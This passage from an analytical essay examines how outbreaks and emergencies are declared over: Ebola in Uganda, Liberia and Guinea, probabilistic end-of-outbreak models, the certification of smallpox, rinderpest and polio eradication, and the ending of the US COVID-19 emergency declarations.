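WHO and Africa CDC jointly declared the outbreak over on 27 August, 42 days after the last discharge. Their statement, reproduced in Hippocratic Post's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak* (2026), calls the extra period an additional safeguard and the July announcement "the interruption of local transmission". That wording avoided openly correcting the minister but left the record somewhat less clear.

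No further case appeared in those weeks, so the outbreak was probably over when Baryomunsi declared its end on 28 July. But he did not yet have the evidence that the usual rule requires.

### Liberia's repeated endings

In Liberia, Ebola came back after the authorities had completed the count. WHO first declared the country free of Ebola on 9 May 2015, but new cases appeared at the end of June. WHO made a second declaration on 3 September, and new cases appeared in November. It made a third on 14 January 2016.

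Charters and Heitman compare the wording of WHO's declarations. In May WHO called Liberia "Ebola free". In September it announced the end of "Ebola transmission in Liberia". In January it said only that the "latest Ebola outbreak" was over, and that it expected more flare-ups. The first phrase means that the virus is absent, the second that people have stopped passing it on, and the third only that one cluster has ended. Each claim required less evidence than the one before it and gave Liberians less reassurance.

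The January declaration was also meant to mark the first time since the epidemic began that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had all gone 42 days without a case. Sierra Leone confirmed a new case the next day. After another cluster of cases in Liberia, WHO declared the country's outbreak over for a fourth time on 9 June (*End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia*, 2016). Charters and Heitman list only the first three declarations.

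Poor surveillance doesn't explain the pattern of such returns well, though it could in principle explain one of them. Between March and November 2015, WHO had identified ten flare-ups in the region that were separate from the original chains of transmission. According to *WHO declares end of Ebola virus transmission in the Republic of Guinea*, from Ireland's health protection authority (HPSC), they appeared to come from virus that had persisted in survivors.

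The 42-day rule works only if patients who have recovered can no longer infect anyone. This is true or nearly true for most patients. But the virus can survive in parts of the body that the immune system reaches poorly, including the testes, and men can pass it on through sex long after their blood tests negative. CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to Ebola public health emergency* gives WHO's estimate that about 1% to 2% of male survivors still shed virus in their semen a year after recovery.

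That percentage matters because the epidemic was so large. In March 2016, PBS reported more than 28,639 infections and 11,316 deaths, which leaves about 17,300 survivors. If half of them were male, 1% to 2% of those would be roughly 90 to 170 men. This estimate is rough because it counts boys as men and leaves out unrecorded cases, and a man who sheds virus does not necessarily infect anyone. In an outbreak like Uganda's, with 18 survivors, the same percentages would usually yield no such men. The rule's assumption had probably been slightly wrong all along, but the error only became visible in an epidemic with thousands of survivors.

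WHO responded by adding a second period. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015) announced 90 days of heightened surveillance after the 42 days, so that health workers could find new cases before they spread. The extra period makes sense as preparation for a flare-up, but it is still much shorter than a year and could not show that every survivor was clear of the virus.

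Guinea later provided a more extreme example. It declared a new Ebola outbreak on 14 February 2021, about five years after the West African epidemic, and WHO and the government declared it over that June. Africanews (2021) reports 16 confirmed cases, 7 probable ones and 12 deaths. Ebola outbreaks usually begin when someone catches the virus from an animal, and investigators at first had no reason to think this one was different. *Resurgence of Ebola virus in 2021 in Guinea suggests a new paradigm for outbreaks* (Keita, Koundouno and colleagues, 2021) then used sequencing to show that the virus was a close descendant of the strain from the earlier epidemic, with far fewer mutations than years of continuous spread would have produced. Most likely, it had lain nearly dormant in a survivor. The genomes suggest a persistent infection but don't identify the person who carried it, so the common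 claim that researchers traced the outbreak to a survivor is slightly too strong.

No practical waiting period would have covered that interval. A government that waited to declare an Ebola outbreak over until every survivor was certainly free of the virus might have to wait for the rest of the survivors' lives.

### Calculating the chance of another case

A fixed count of days without cases is the same for an outbreak of three cases as for one of three thousand. Several groups of epidemiologists have proposed calculating the probability that more cases will appear, and declaring the outbreak over when that probability falls below a threshold such as 5% or 1%.

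Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto (2016) did this in *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015*. MERS is a respiratory disease that a coronavirus causes. Their method starts from the dates on which all the known patients fell ill. For each patient it uses the probability $p_y$ of infecting $y$ other people, and the share $F(s)$ of onward cases that would have appeared within $s$ days of that patient's own first symptoms. If patient $i$ fell ill on day $t_i$, the probability that at least one more case will appear after day $t$ is

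$$P(t) = 1 - \prod_i \sum_{y=0}^{\infty} p_y\,F(t-t_i)^y.$$

The sum is the chance that everyone whom patient $i$ infected has already fallen ill. The product combines those chances across all the patients.

South Korea's last patients fell ill in early July 2015, so by this method the risk of another case was very small by early August. The authorities did not declare the outbreak over until late December. They were counting 28 days, twice the longest usual incubation period for MERS, and could not start until the last patient, who died in November, was no longer a possible source of infection. The method dates the end from the onset of illness, so a long stay in hospital doesn't delay it. Whether that is an advantage or a weakness depends on how well the hospital isolates the patient, which is much the same disagreement as in Uganda.

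Djaafara and colleagues (2021), in *A quantitative framework for defining the end of an infectious disease outbreak*, simulated Ebola outbreaks and estimated how confident one could be that each was over. The results depended most on how many people each case infected, what share of cases health services reported, and how long the last known patient was ill. They concluded that a wait of 42 days after the last patient's recovery or death is too short and too sensitive to missed cases. They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after that patient's first symptoms, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance before the outbreak is officially declared over. This sequence gave more than 95% confidence in most of their scenarios.

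In Uganda, the proposal would have made little difference to the first date. Sixty-three days from the last reported case is 23 August, and the man must have fallen ill somewhat before his case was reported, so a preliminary declaration might have come about a week before WHO's. The official end would not have come until about November. The government was already impatient with the 42-day wait and would presumably have disliked a longer one even more.

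In *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations*, Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019) asked how sensitive surveillance must be to justify the 42-day rule when some cases may be missed. Sensitivity is the probability that a search would find the threat if it were there. In their simple model of Ebola, health services must report 79% of cases for 42 days without a reported case to give 95% confidence that the outbreak is over. If they report only 40%, the same confidence takes 62 days.

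Parag and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations in real time* that under-reporting makes an outbreak look finished too soon, while mistaking imported cases for local ones makes it look finished too late, because they look like continuing local transmission. This partly supports the argument of Uganda's ministry, since an infection caught in the DRC is not evidence of transmission in Kampala. But the patient can still infect people there, so the calculation should include him as a possible source.

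### A worked example

A simpler model shows why missed cases matter so much. Suppose the last known patient infects a random number of people, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean $R$. A share $F$ of them would have fallen ill by now, and health services report a share $r$ of those who fall ill. Each onward case then has probability $rF$ of being known already and $1-rF$ of being unseen. The number of unseen cases is also Poisson, with mean $R(1-rF)$, so the chance that at least one exists is

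$$P = 1 - e^{-R(1-rF)}.$$

Suppose $R=1$ and $F=0.99$, roughly the value of $F$ one might hope for after 42 days. If health services report every case, $P = 1-e^{-0.01}$, or about 1%. If they report 80% of cases, $P = 1-e^{-0.208}$, or about 19%. The table gives the chance of an unseen onward case for other values, still with $R=1$.

| Share of cases reported | 95% would have fallen ill | 99% would have fallen ill | Everyone would have fallen ill |
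|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| 80% | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| 50% | 41% | 40% | 39% |

Waiting removes the risk if all cases are reported. If 80% are reported, even an unlimited wait lowers the risk only from 19% to 18%, while raising reporting to 95% lowers it to 6% without a longer wait.

This model follows only one generation of infections, so these percentages are not the chance that an outbreak is continuing and shouldn't be compared directly with Thompson and colleagues' 95% confidence. An unseen patient may have recovered weeks ago without infecting anyone. If he did infect others, they might infect more people, and each new case would give doctors another chance to notice the chain. A longer wait therefore helps in Thompson and colleagues' model but hardly helps in this one.

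The 19% also depends on the Poisson assumption, which makes the number of unseen cases independent of the number of reported ones, so the absence of reported onward cases doesn't change the probability of unseen ones. In real Ebola outbreaks, a few patients cause a large share of the infections, so a patient with no reported onward cases probably infected nobody. Replacing the Poisson distribution with a strongly uneven one (a negative binomial with dispersion parameter 0.2 and the same mean) reduces the 19% to about 4%.

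The example is also too optimistic because it leaves out people infected by earlier patients, new arrivals from across a border, and survivors who carry the virus for years. It assumes $r$ is known, but in practice officials have to estimate how many cases they are missing, partly from the cases they have found.

The model also helps explain the disagreement between Uganda and WHO. Twelve days after the last discharge, $F$ could have been well short of 99%, and WHO wanted to wait until it was higher. The ministry was in effect arguing that $R$ was very small, because the last patient was in isolation, and that $r$ was close to one, because it had traced every contact. A small enough $R$ would have made the wait unnecessary. With $R=0.1$, the chance of an unseen case is below 10% whatever the other two values are. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of $R$ for that patient, so this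 shows only that the ministry's argument could have been sound.

Waiting longer before declaring an outbreak over helps only if someone might notice a new case during the extra days. If nobody is looking, sixty days without a reported case are no better evidence than one.

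## Certifying that a disease no longer exists

Eradication is the permanent end of a disease's natural transmission everywhere, and elimination is the same within one region. To certify eradication, an official body must establish that transmission has ended in every country, including those at war and those that admit no inspectors. Official bodies have certified the eradication of two diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle, and of two of the three types of wild poliovirus.

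The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, whose rash appeared on 26 October 1977. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the world free of the disease. The official history of the campaign by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) gives the fullest account of what happened in between, particularly in its chapter *The Certification of Eradication*. Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, chaired the commission that certified eradication, and Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, had run WHO's campaign until 1977. They were partly assessing their own work, although they describe several of its mistakes frankly.

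### Two years without a case

In 1971 a WHO expert committee defined the eradication of smallpox as "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus". That definition works only for a disease that, unusually, spreads only from people who are ill. Smallpox had no animal host, it did not lie dormant in survivors, and the few people who caught it without symptoms did not pass it on. Ebola has an animal host and can lie dormant in survivors.

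To be certified free of smallpox, a country had to go at least two years without a known case while actively looking for more. The number was arbitrary, and the experts who chose it in 1967 hardly discussed it. Later experience suggested that it was longer than necessary. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, but none later. WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough after a vigorous campaign, but kept to two.

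Malawi, which reported its last case in December 1969, gave less reason for confidence. A companion chapter, *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, describes how a WHO epidemiologist visited a remote southern district in April 1972 and found 48 people with scars from infections between April 1970 and February 1971. The virus had spread for up to 14 months after the last report and then died out by itself. A two-year count from December 1969 would still have given the right answer, because it would have ended about ten months after the last of these infections, but the health service would not have known about the outbreak.

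### Searching for cases

Each country where smallpox had recently spread wrote a "country report". It gave the share of clinics that sent in their regular reports, the results of special searches, the specimens sent to laboratories and a register of rumours. The search teams usually tried to reach communities with at least 20–25% of the population. In the last countries to get rid of smallpox, they searched the whole country house to house several times. Other staff then revisited up to a tenth of the places each month to check the searchers' work.

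Facial scars were often the most useful evidence. About 70% of survivors of the severe Asian form of smallpox had permanent pockmarks, so the age of the youngest scarred child showed roughly when the disease had last been present. In western Africa, the teams examined children up to the age of 15. Some of these children must have caught smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no scars at all had probably not looked properly.

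Searching for smallpox scars failed in the Horn of Africa, where the last cases were of a milder form that left recognisable scars on only about 7% of patients. Health workers there looked for chickenpox, which doctors could confuse with mild smallpox, reasoning that a system able to find one would find the other. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested 288 specimens from around the world in 1974 and more than 4,200 a year in 1978 and 1979. No specimen collected after October 1977 came from a natural case of smallpox.

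Smallpox campaigns offered rewards for reporting cases because officials hid them. Indonesia introduced rewards after discovering that local officials had suppressed reports for fear of punishment. In India, a health officer who reported smallpox risked being transferred for having vaccinated badly, and a reward encouraged junior staff to bypass him. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case caught from another person. Reports came from France and the United States as well as from poorer countries, but all were false alarms and nobody collected the money. Searchers also asked villagers how large the reward was. The amount had changed several times, so the answer showed how recently the campaign had reached them.

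Governments concealed cases too. Henderson told the American state broadcaster VOA (2009) that Somalia had been hiding cases and that he got his reports from the Russian embassy.

### How much a clean search proves

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the disease persists. Let $s$ be the surveillance sensitivity of one round. If the disease does persist, $n$ rounds all miss it with probability $(1-s)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is absent after $n$ clean rounds is

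$$P(\text{absent}) = \frac{1-p}{1-p+p(1-s)^n}.$$

Suppose the disease is initially as likely to be present as absent ($p=0.5$), and five rounds of searching find nothing. If each round has a sensitivity of 0.5, the probability that the disease is absent rises to about 97%. If the sensitivity is only 0.1, it rises to about 63%, and reaching 97% would take 33 rounds that found nothing. This is why the staff put so much effort into checking the searchers. Repeat visits, chickenpox reports and questions about the reward all gave rough estimates of $s$.

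The starting belief also matters. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the disease persists will be 78% sure after the five good rounds and 16% sure after the five poor ones.

The formula also assumes that each round has an independent chance of finding the disease, which is false if the teams keep missing the same places. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a surviving outbreak would be somewhere nobody can search. Then, starting from $p=0.5$, no number of clean rounds elsewhere can raise the probability of absence above 91%.

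That was a practical problem in the Ogaden, a desert region where Ethiopia had its last known case in August 1976. Somali forces overran the region in July 1977, and Ethiopia retook the towns eight months later. *The Completion of Global Certification*, another chapter of the history, explains that Ethiopian teams searched when the fighting allowed. When it didn't, staff worked from the Somali side or investigated rumours among refugees. Between November 1978 and April 1979, surveillance workers in the accessible parts of Ethiopia visited 20,322 of the country's 20,828 farmers' associations and found no smallpox.

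### Choosing people who doubted it

Independent commissions of foreign experts judged the dossiers, but the first, for South America in 1973, was not very independent. The government of Brazil, which had recorded the continent's last case, insisted that a senior Brazilian health official chair it. The commission examined the records superficially. It correctly concluded that smallpox had gone, but recommended that the whole continent go on vaccinating as before, which largely defeated the purpose of certification.

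WHO did better in Indonesia the next year. It asked neighbouring governments to nominate commission members, since their own people would be at risk if the commission was wrong. The Australian and Malaysian members arrived extremely doubtful. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought smallpox was almost certainly spreading in the slums of Jakarta. The staff were pleased, because a sceptic who changed his mind would be more convincing to others. An Indonesian official on the commission invited it to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". Later commissions rarely included anyone from the country under review.

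A commission typically spent a few days on the dossier and one to three weeks in the field. Its members chose the villages themselves, concentrating on areas where the records were poor or the risk was high. They could examine only a tiny part of the population, so they were judging whether the health service would have noticed smallpox.

Each commission could declare either that it was satisfied or that it would be once the country had taken certain further measures. The second verdict let it refuse a certificate without accusing anyone of failure. But governments and WHO staff had put years into the programme, and wording that implied eventual success must have made it harder to say no outright.

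WHO had the same conflict of interest on a larger scale. Its staff had run the campaign and could not credibly certify its success, so in 1978 the Director-General appointed a Global Commission of outside scientists and health officials. The separation was not complete, because Henderson, who had by then left WHO, was a member. Of the 79 countries subject to special measures, international commissions certified 63, and the Global Commission assessed the other 16 from expert visits and detailed reports. The remaining 121 countries and territories only had to sign a statement that they had seen no case for two years.

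### China's changing last case

China, which had about a quarter of the world's people, told the World Health Assembly in 1973 that it had eradicated smallpox by 1959. It saw no reason to prove this, and in 1978 it refused a visit meant to "certify" it. Meanwhile, WHO staff had been asking travellers to China to look for pockmarked children, and none had seen any. A survey of 2,350 Tibetan refugees in Nepal found 43 people with scars, all aged 14 or older.

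WHO officials spent months assuring the Chinese that they did not doubt their word and only wanted documents that would convince other countries. Fenner and an American colleague finally toured Beijing, Shanghai and Yunnan province in July 1979. That August, eight members of the Global Commission favoured certifying China at once, five wanted to discuss it first and six did not answer. The Commission waited for more information about Tibet and certified China on 9 December, the same day its members signed the parchment declaring the world free of smallpox.

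China's date for its last smallpox case kept changing. A 1978 government document gave March 1960, and the records that Fenner saw gave 1961. In the 1980s a Chinese scientist disclosed more than 300 further cases in northern China between 1962 and 1965. Vaccine had run short, and traditional healers had gone back to variolation, the practice of deliberately infecting people with smallpox to make them immune.

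The Commission had therefore certified China on the basis of an incorrect history. Its conclusion was still true, because fourteen years had passed since the real last case and pockmark surveys in the border regions had found no recent infections. If the healers' virus had survived into the late 1970s, a two-week inspection of three places might well have missed it.

### Why Cold War rivals accepted the finding

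The Soviet Union first proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide in 1958, when its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, made the case in Minneapolis and quoted Thomas Jefferson to his hosts. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the United States eventually paid for much of the campaign and the Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that both countries wanted to stop imported cases and impress developing countries, and that WHO gave them a forum for pursuing these aims. Henderson, in a 2008 interview with the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, agreed that no single country could have run the programme.

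These motives explain the campaign, but people probably believed its result more because of how the certification was designed. Americans, Soviets and a Chinese delegate all signed the parchment, and laboratories in both superpowers tested the specimens, so neither side had to rely on the other's experts. Neither side had much to gain from a false certificate either, since smallpox would have visibly reappeared in populations that had stopped vaccinating.

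The rivals could also accept the finding without trusting each other about weapons. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalls strong mutual suspicion that smallpox research might serve biological warfare. The American armed forces kept vaccinating recruits against smallpox into the 1980s.

Some of the suspicion was justified. Pyotr Burgasov, a Soviet member of the Global Commission, said in 2001 that a Soviet weapons test had caused an outbreak in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, in 1971. Ten people fell ill, three of them died, and Moscow did not tell WHO. The outbreak did not make the 1979 finding false, because the Soviet Union only had to declare that it had seen no cases in the previous two years. But the concealment suggests that the process could not have uncovered something a major power was determined to hide.

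### What the certificate left out

In August 1978, ten months after Maalin's rash appeared, Janet Parker caught smallpox and died. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England. Her mother also caught it but recovered. The outbreak was linked to a smallpox laboratory at the university. The laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, had served on the commissions that certified Afghanistan and Pakistan free of smallpox in 1976.

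The Global Commission did not restart the two-year count. The 1971 criterion excluded "well-defined and contained importations", and the Commission put a laboratory escape in the same category. WHO was stricter with Uganda in 2026, saying that even an imported Ebola case would restart the count. The smallpox decision was still reasonable, since the claim concerned natural transmission and the outbreak had ended with Parker's mother, but it meant that a disease could be officially eradicated while people could still catch it.

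The experts had deliberately left laboratory stocks out of the criterion. Some had wanted eradication to include the destruction of all virus, but nobody could check every freezer, so WHO relied on persuasion instead. At least 76 laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s, and at least 14 still had it by July 1978. By 2000 the only acknowledged stocks were in Atlanta and at Koltsovo in Siberia. *From Russia, without love* (2000) reports a plan to destroy them by 2002, but both governments kept their stocks. In 2014 workers clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, which supports the experts' view that a complete check was impossible.

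### Rinderpest

Rinderpest was a viral disease that killed most of the cattle it infected. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001. The World Organisation for Animal Health recognised every country as free of it in May 2011, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization declared the world free of it that June.

The main difference from smallpox was that countries had to stop vaccinating against rinderpest before it could be certified as gone, whereas smallpox certification was meant to give the remaining countries the confidence to stop. Both infection and vaccination leave antibodies in an animal's blood, so vets could not use antibodies to detect hidden infection while farmers were still vaccinating. Once vaccination had ended, antibodies in a young animal would be a warning that the virus was still circulating. This method puts herds at some risk if the virus remains, but it produces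 much better evidence. Vets could also restrict the movement of cattle and slaughter infected herds. Charters and Heitman cite these powers as a reason why regional elimination works for livestock and is so difficult for people.

### Polio: a true certificate and a bad decision

Polio eradication is much harder to certify than smallpox eradication was because most people infected with polio never look ill. Wild type 1 virus paralyses roughly one in 200 of the people it infects, and type 2 about one in 2,000. If 200 people caught type 2, there would be about a 90% chance that none would be paralysed. Surveillance therefore combines reports of paralysed children with tests of sewage.

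An independent commission modeled on the one for smallpox certified in September 2015 that wild poliovirus type 2 had been eradicated. It was last detected in circulation in 1999, in northern India. The commission certified the eradication of wild type 3 in October 2019, seven years after the last case, in Nigeria. Wild type 1 still circulates, and polio remains a public health emergency of international concern.

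The type 2 certificate led directly to a change in the oral polio vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus that vaccinated children excrete. Where few people are immune, this virus can pass from child to child for months and regain the ability to paralyse. Type 2 vaccine virus had caused more than 90% of the cases in the resulting outbreaks over the previous decade. With wild type 2 virus gone, the type 2 part of the vaccine seemed to be doing more harm than good. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 only.

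Vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed 2 people in 2016, 96 in 2017, about 70 in 2018, 366 in 2019 and more than 1,000 in 2020. The polio that returned to Gaza in 2024 was also vaccine-derived type 2. That year, an evaluation commissioned by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, called the switch an "unqualified failure". It estimated that more than 3,300 children had been paralysed and that the response had cost more than $1.3 billion.

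The certificate was correct that wild type 2 poliovirus had gone, and the virus has not come back, apart from laboratory accidents. But the decision to withdraw the type 2 oral vaccine also depended on vaccine-derived type 2 having stopped spreading, or on health workers being able to stop any remaining spread quickly. The commission had not certified either condition, and neither was met. Sewage from Maiduguri, in north-eastern Nigeria, contained the vaccine-derived virus in March 2016, a month before the vaccine was withdrawn.

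The planners knew about this risk. They had made the switch conditional on there being no persistent vaccine-derived outbreaks, and they wanted children to receive at least one dose of injected vaccine, which contains no live virus. The evaluation found that vaccination campaigns before the switch had been too weak to stop the existing outbreaks, and that responses afterwards were slow and too limited. Injected vaccine also ran short in dozens of countries. The emergency stockpile was live type 2 vaccine, so a campaign that reached too few children could stop one outbreak and start another.

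There is still a case for the switch. The old vaccine would have continued to paralyse some children, and much of the evaluation's criticism concerns how the programme carried out the plan. But the planners could see the quality of the campaigns before April 2016, and they could have waited. After the switch, each month of delay added more newborns who would grow up without intestinal immunity to type 2. A more stable type 2 vaccine, less likely to regain the ability to paralyse, came into use only in 2021.

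The programme treated the type 3 certificate more cautiously. The oral vaccine still contains type 3, and the programme plans to stop using the vaccine altogether only after type 1 is eradicated.

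## How the United States ended its COVID-19 emergencies in 2023

In early 2020, federal officials issued several COVID-19 declarations under separate laws, each with its own rules for ending a declaration. The national emergency ended in April 2023, and the public health emergency expired on 11 May, shortly after WHO ended the PHEIC. The declaration that protects makers of vaccines and tests from lawsuits runs until the end of 2029.

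| Instrument | Who can end it | How it ends | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | The president, or Congress by a joint resolution that becomes law | Joint resolution | 10 April 2023 |
| Public health emergency | Health secretary | Secretary let it lapse | 11 May 2023 |
| Order for expelling migrants ("Title 42") | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Expired with the public health emergency | 11 May 2023 |
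| Emergency authorisation of tests and devices | Health secretary | Secretary's determination of June 2026 | 26 December 2026 |
| Emergency authorisation of drugs and vaccines | Health secretary | Secretary's determination of June 2026 | 29 June 2027 |
| Protection from lawsuits (PREP Act) | Health secretary | Date in the declaration | 31 December 2029 |

### Who could end each one

Alex Azar, then secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), declared the public health emergency on 31 January 2020 under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. The declaration helped HHS waive rules of the public insurance programmes, and Congress later made other relief depend on it. Under section 319, as published on the government site GovInfo, such an emergency ends when the secretary declares that it no longer exists, or after 90 days. Azar and his successor, Xavier Becerra, renewed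 it thirteen times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023).

Neither of them declared that the emergency no longer existed. On 9 February 2023 Becerra renewed it two months early, so the new 90 days would end on 11 May, and told state governors that this renewal would be the last. His final determination was therefore that the emergency still existed. Two days before it lapsed, HHS (2023) wrote that it was planning for the emergency to expire "based on current COVID-19 trends". Presumably Becerra could have renewed it again if deaths had risen.

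President Trump declared the national emergency on 13 March 2020 under the National Emergencies Act, which gives a president access to standby powers in other laws. A president can end such an emergency by proclamation or let it lapse on its anniversary, but Congress ended this one. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–3* (2023) terminates the emergency in a single sentence and gives no reason. The House passed it 229 to 197 and the Senate 68 to 23, according to Little Apple Post's *Biden finally signs bill to end COVID national emergency* (2023). The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, reports that President Biden opposed the measure but signed it on 10 April, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The House majority was well short of two-thirds, so a veto would probably have held, but he may have thought one more month was not worth a veto.

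The Act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, the House and Senate seem to read this as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution. So in practice, nothing forced Congress to examine the evidence at regular intervals.

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act allows the health secretary to protect people who make, distribute or administer medical products from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. Azar issued the COVID-19 declaration in March 2020 and backdated it to 4 February. The secretary chooses the end date and can move it. Becerra extended the protection to the end of 2024, and then to the end of 2029 in HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness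 Act* (2024). He needed to find only a "credible risk" that COVID-19 would cause an emergency in future, not that one existed. Senators Mike Lee and Rand Paul want to remove COVID-19 vaccines from the protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield*.

Emergency use authorisations, which let people use medical products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved, stayed in force when the public health emergency lapsed. They rest on separate declarations. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, such a declaration ends when the health secretary determines that the circumstances behind it no longer exist.

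In August 2025 the FDA revoked the emergency use authorisations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines and approved vaccines for people at higher risk. Kennedy, the health secretary, said he had kept his promise to end the COVID-19 emergency, according to RAPS (2025), a society for people who work in medical regulation. The public health emergency had lapsed more than two years earlier. On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified the remaining authorisations. FDA's *FAQs on Testing for SARS-CoV-2* gives the end date for tests and devices, and its *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page gives the end date for drugs and biological products, including vaccines. HHS's reason was that approved treatments were now broadly available, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). That reason is about the supply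 of medicines, so it would hold even if infections were rising.

None of these laws sets an epidemiological criterion for ending an emergency. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that public health emergencies have no universal legal definition and no established threshold of urgency or severity. A joint resolution needs only enough votes to pass. Fortune (2023) called the May ending "both a scientific and political judgment", which seems right, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each.

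### From Biden's remark to the lapse

On 18 September 2022, Biden said in a television interview that the pandemic was over. About 400 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 at the time. The remark had no legal effect, and Becerra renewed the public health emergency less than four weeks later. But according to Hodge (2023) in *Out Like a Lion*, the remark immediately prompted calls to end the state and national emergencies. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Biden signs bill terminating COVID emergency* reports that the Senate voted 62–36 in November to end the national emergency.

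On 30 January 2023 the White House told Congress in a letter that it would extend both emergencies to 11 May and then end them. *Biden administration will end COVID-19 emergencies on May 11* (Haslett, 2023) quotes the letter, in which the White House described the plan as consistent with its earlier promises to give at least 60 days' notice. The House was about to vote on ending both emergencies immediately. It passed a bill to end the public health emergency on 31 January and the resolution to end the national emergency on 1 February. The bill never became law, but the timing suggests the votes influenced when the White House announced its plan.

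More people were dying of COVID-19 that winter than when Biden made his remark. Hodge gives an average of nearly 495 deaths a day for the first weeks of 2023. By late March, when the Senate passed the resolution, the average was about 230 a day, according to CDC data cited by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023), which compares it with about 3,400 a day at the peak in January 2021. In May, HHS said that deaths had fallen 95% since January 2021. If HHS was measuring from that peak, about 170 people a day were still dying.

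The 95% fall is measured from about the worst point of the pandemic, which makes it look as large as possible. The fall since September 2022 was closer to 60%, still substantial. But the White House had chosen the end date in January, when deaths were higher than in September, so it was relying on a forecast that deaths would fall, which they did.

### Separating the effects from the declaration

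By May 2023 many measures once tied to the public health emergency had their own end dates. The most important was a guarantee of continued coverage under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. During the pandemic the federal government gave states extra money for Medicaid on the condition that they did not remove people who no longer qualified. Enrolment reached a record, and the share of Americans without insurance fell to about 8%. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *COVID-19 National Public Health Emergency Termination* (2023), Congress separated this guarantee from the emergency in December 2022 and set it to end on 31 March 2023. Five states had begun removing people by 1 April.

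HHS had forecast in August 2022 that 15 million people would lose coverage under Medicaid or the related programme for children. States eventually removed about 25 million, though some soon re-enrolled and others had other insurance. The removals would have begun in April even if Becerra had kept renewing the emergency, because Congress had passed a law separating Medicaid's coverage protections from it. The Migration Policy Institute notes that the same law also separated extra food benefits from the emergency.

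The December law also kept most of the relaxed rules on telehealth (medical appointments by phone or video) until the end of 2024. Two days before the emergency lapsed, the Drug Enforcement Administration gave doctors another six months to prescribe controlled drugs without first seeing the patient in person. Other measures did stop on 11 May:

- Hospitals lost a 20% increase in what Medicare, the public programme for older people, paid them for treating COVID-19 patients.
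- Private insurers no longer had to pay for up to eight home tests a month.
- Medicare again required a three-day hospital stay before it would pay for a nursing home.

In March 2020 the CDC issued an order known as Title 42, after the part of the federal code that permits it. The order let officials turn away migrants at the border, including asylum seekers, on the ground that they might spread disease. Hodge says officials turned away more than two million people, a figure that probably counts repeated attempts. In April 2022 the CDC announced that it would end the order the following month. Nearly half the states sued, and a federal court in Louisiana blocked the CDC from doing so. In November a court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the order had to end, but in December the Supreme Court kept it in force while it considered the case.

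The CDC can issue an expulsion order without a public health emergency, but this one was to last only until the emergency expired or the CDC decided to end it, whichever came first. When the emergency lapsed, the expulsions stopped, and a week later the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot. The expiry clause ended the policy after the CDC had failed to do so by announcing that public health no longer required it. The underlying judgement about public health was much the same in both cases.

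The lapse also reduced the information available about the disease. HHS could no longer require laboratories to report COVID-19 test results, so in some places the CDC could not calculate what share of tests were positive. Hospitals had to report weekly instead of daily, and only until April 2024. HHS said the CDC would still have more data than it had for other respiratory illnesses, and hospital data may well have been the better guide to severe disease by then, since many people were testing themselves at home. But the government was reducing surveillance when it might have needed it to detect that it had ended the emergency too early. WHO, by contrast, had increased surveillance after Guinea's Ebola outbreak in 2015.

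### Was it orderly, and was it on time?

James Hodge, a professor of law at Arizona State University, wrote *Out Like a Lion* in early 2023, before the emergency lapsed. He argued that the ending would be legally turbulent because so many other measures depended on the public health emergency. Millions of people would lose insurance, and hospitals facing another wave would lose the relaxed rules on staffing and telehealth. Courts might also doubt that the FDA could keep authorising emergency products after the government had let the emergency lapse. He called it "specious" to think that the ending would settle the legal fight over the border.

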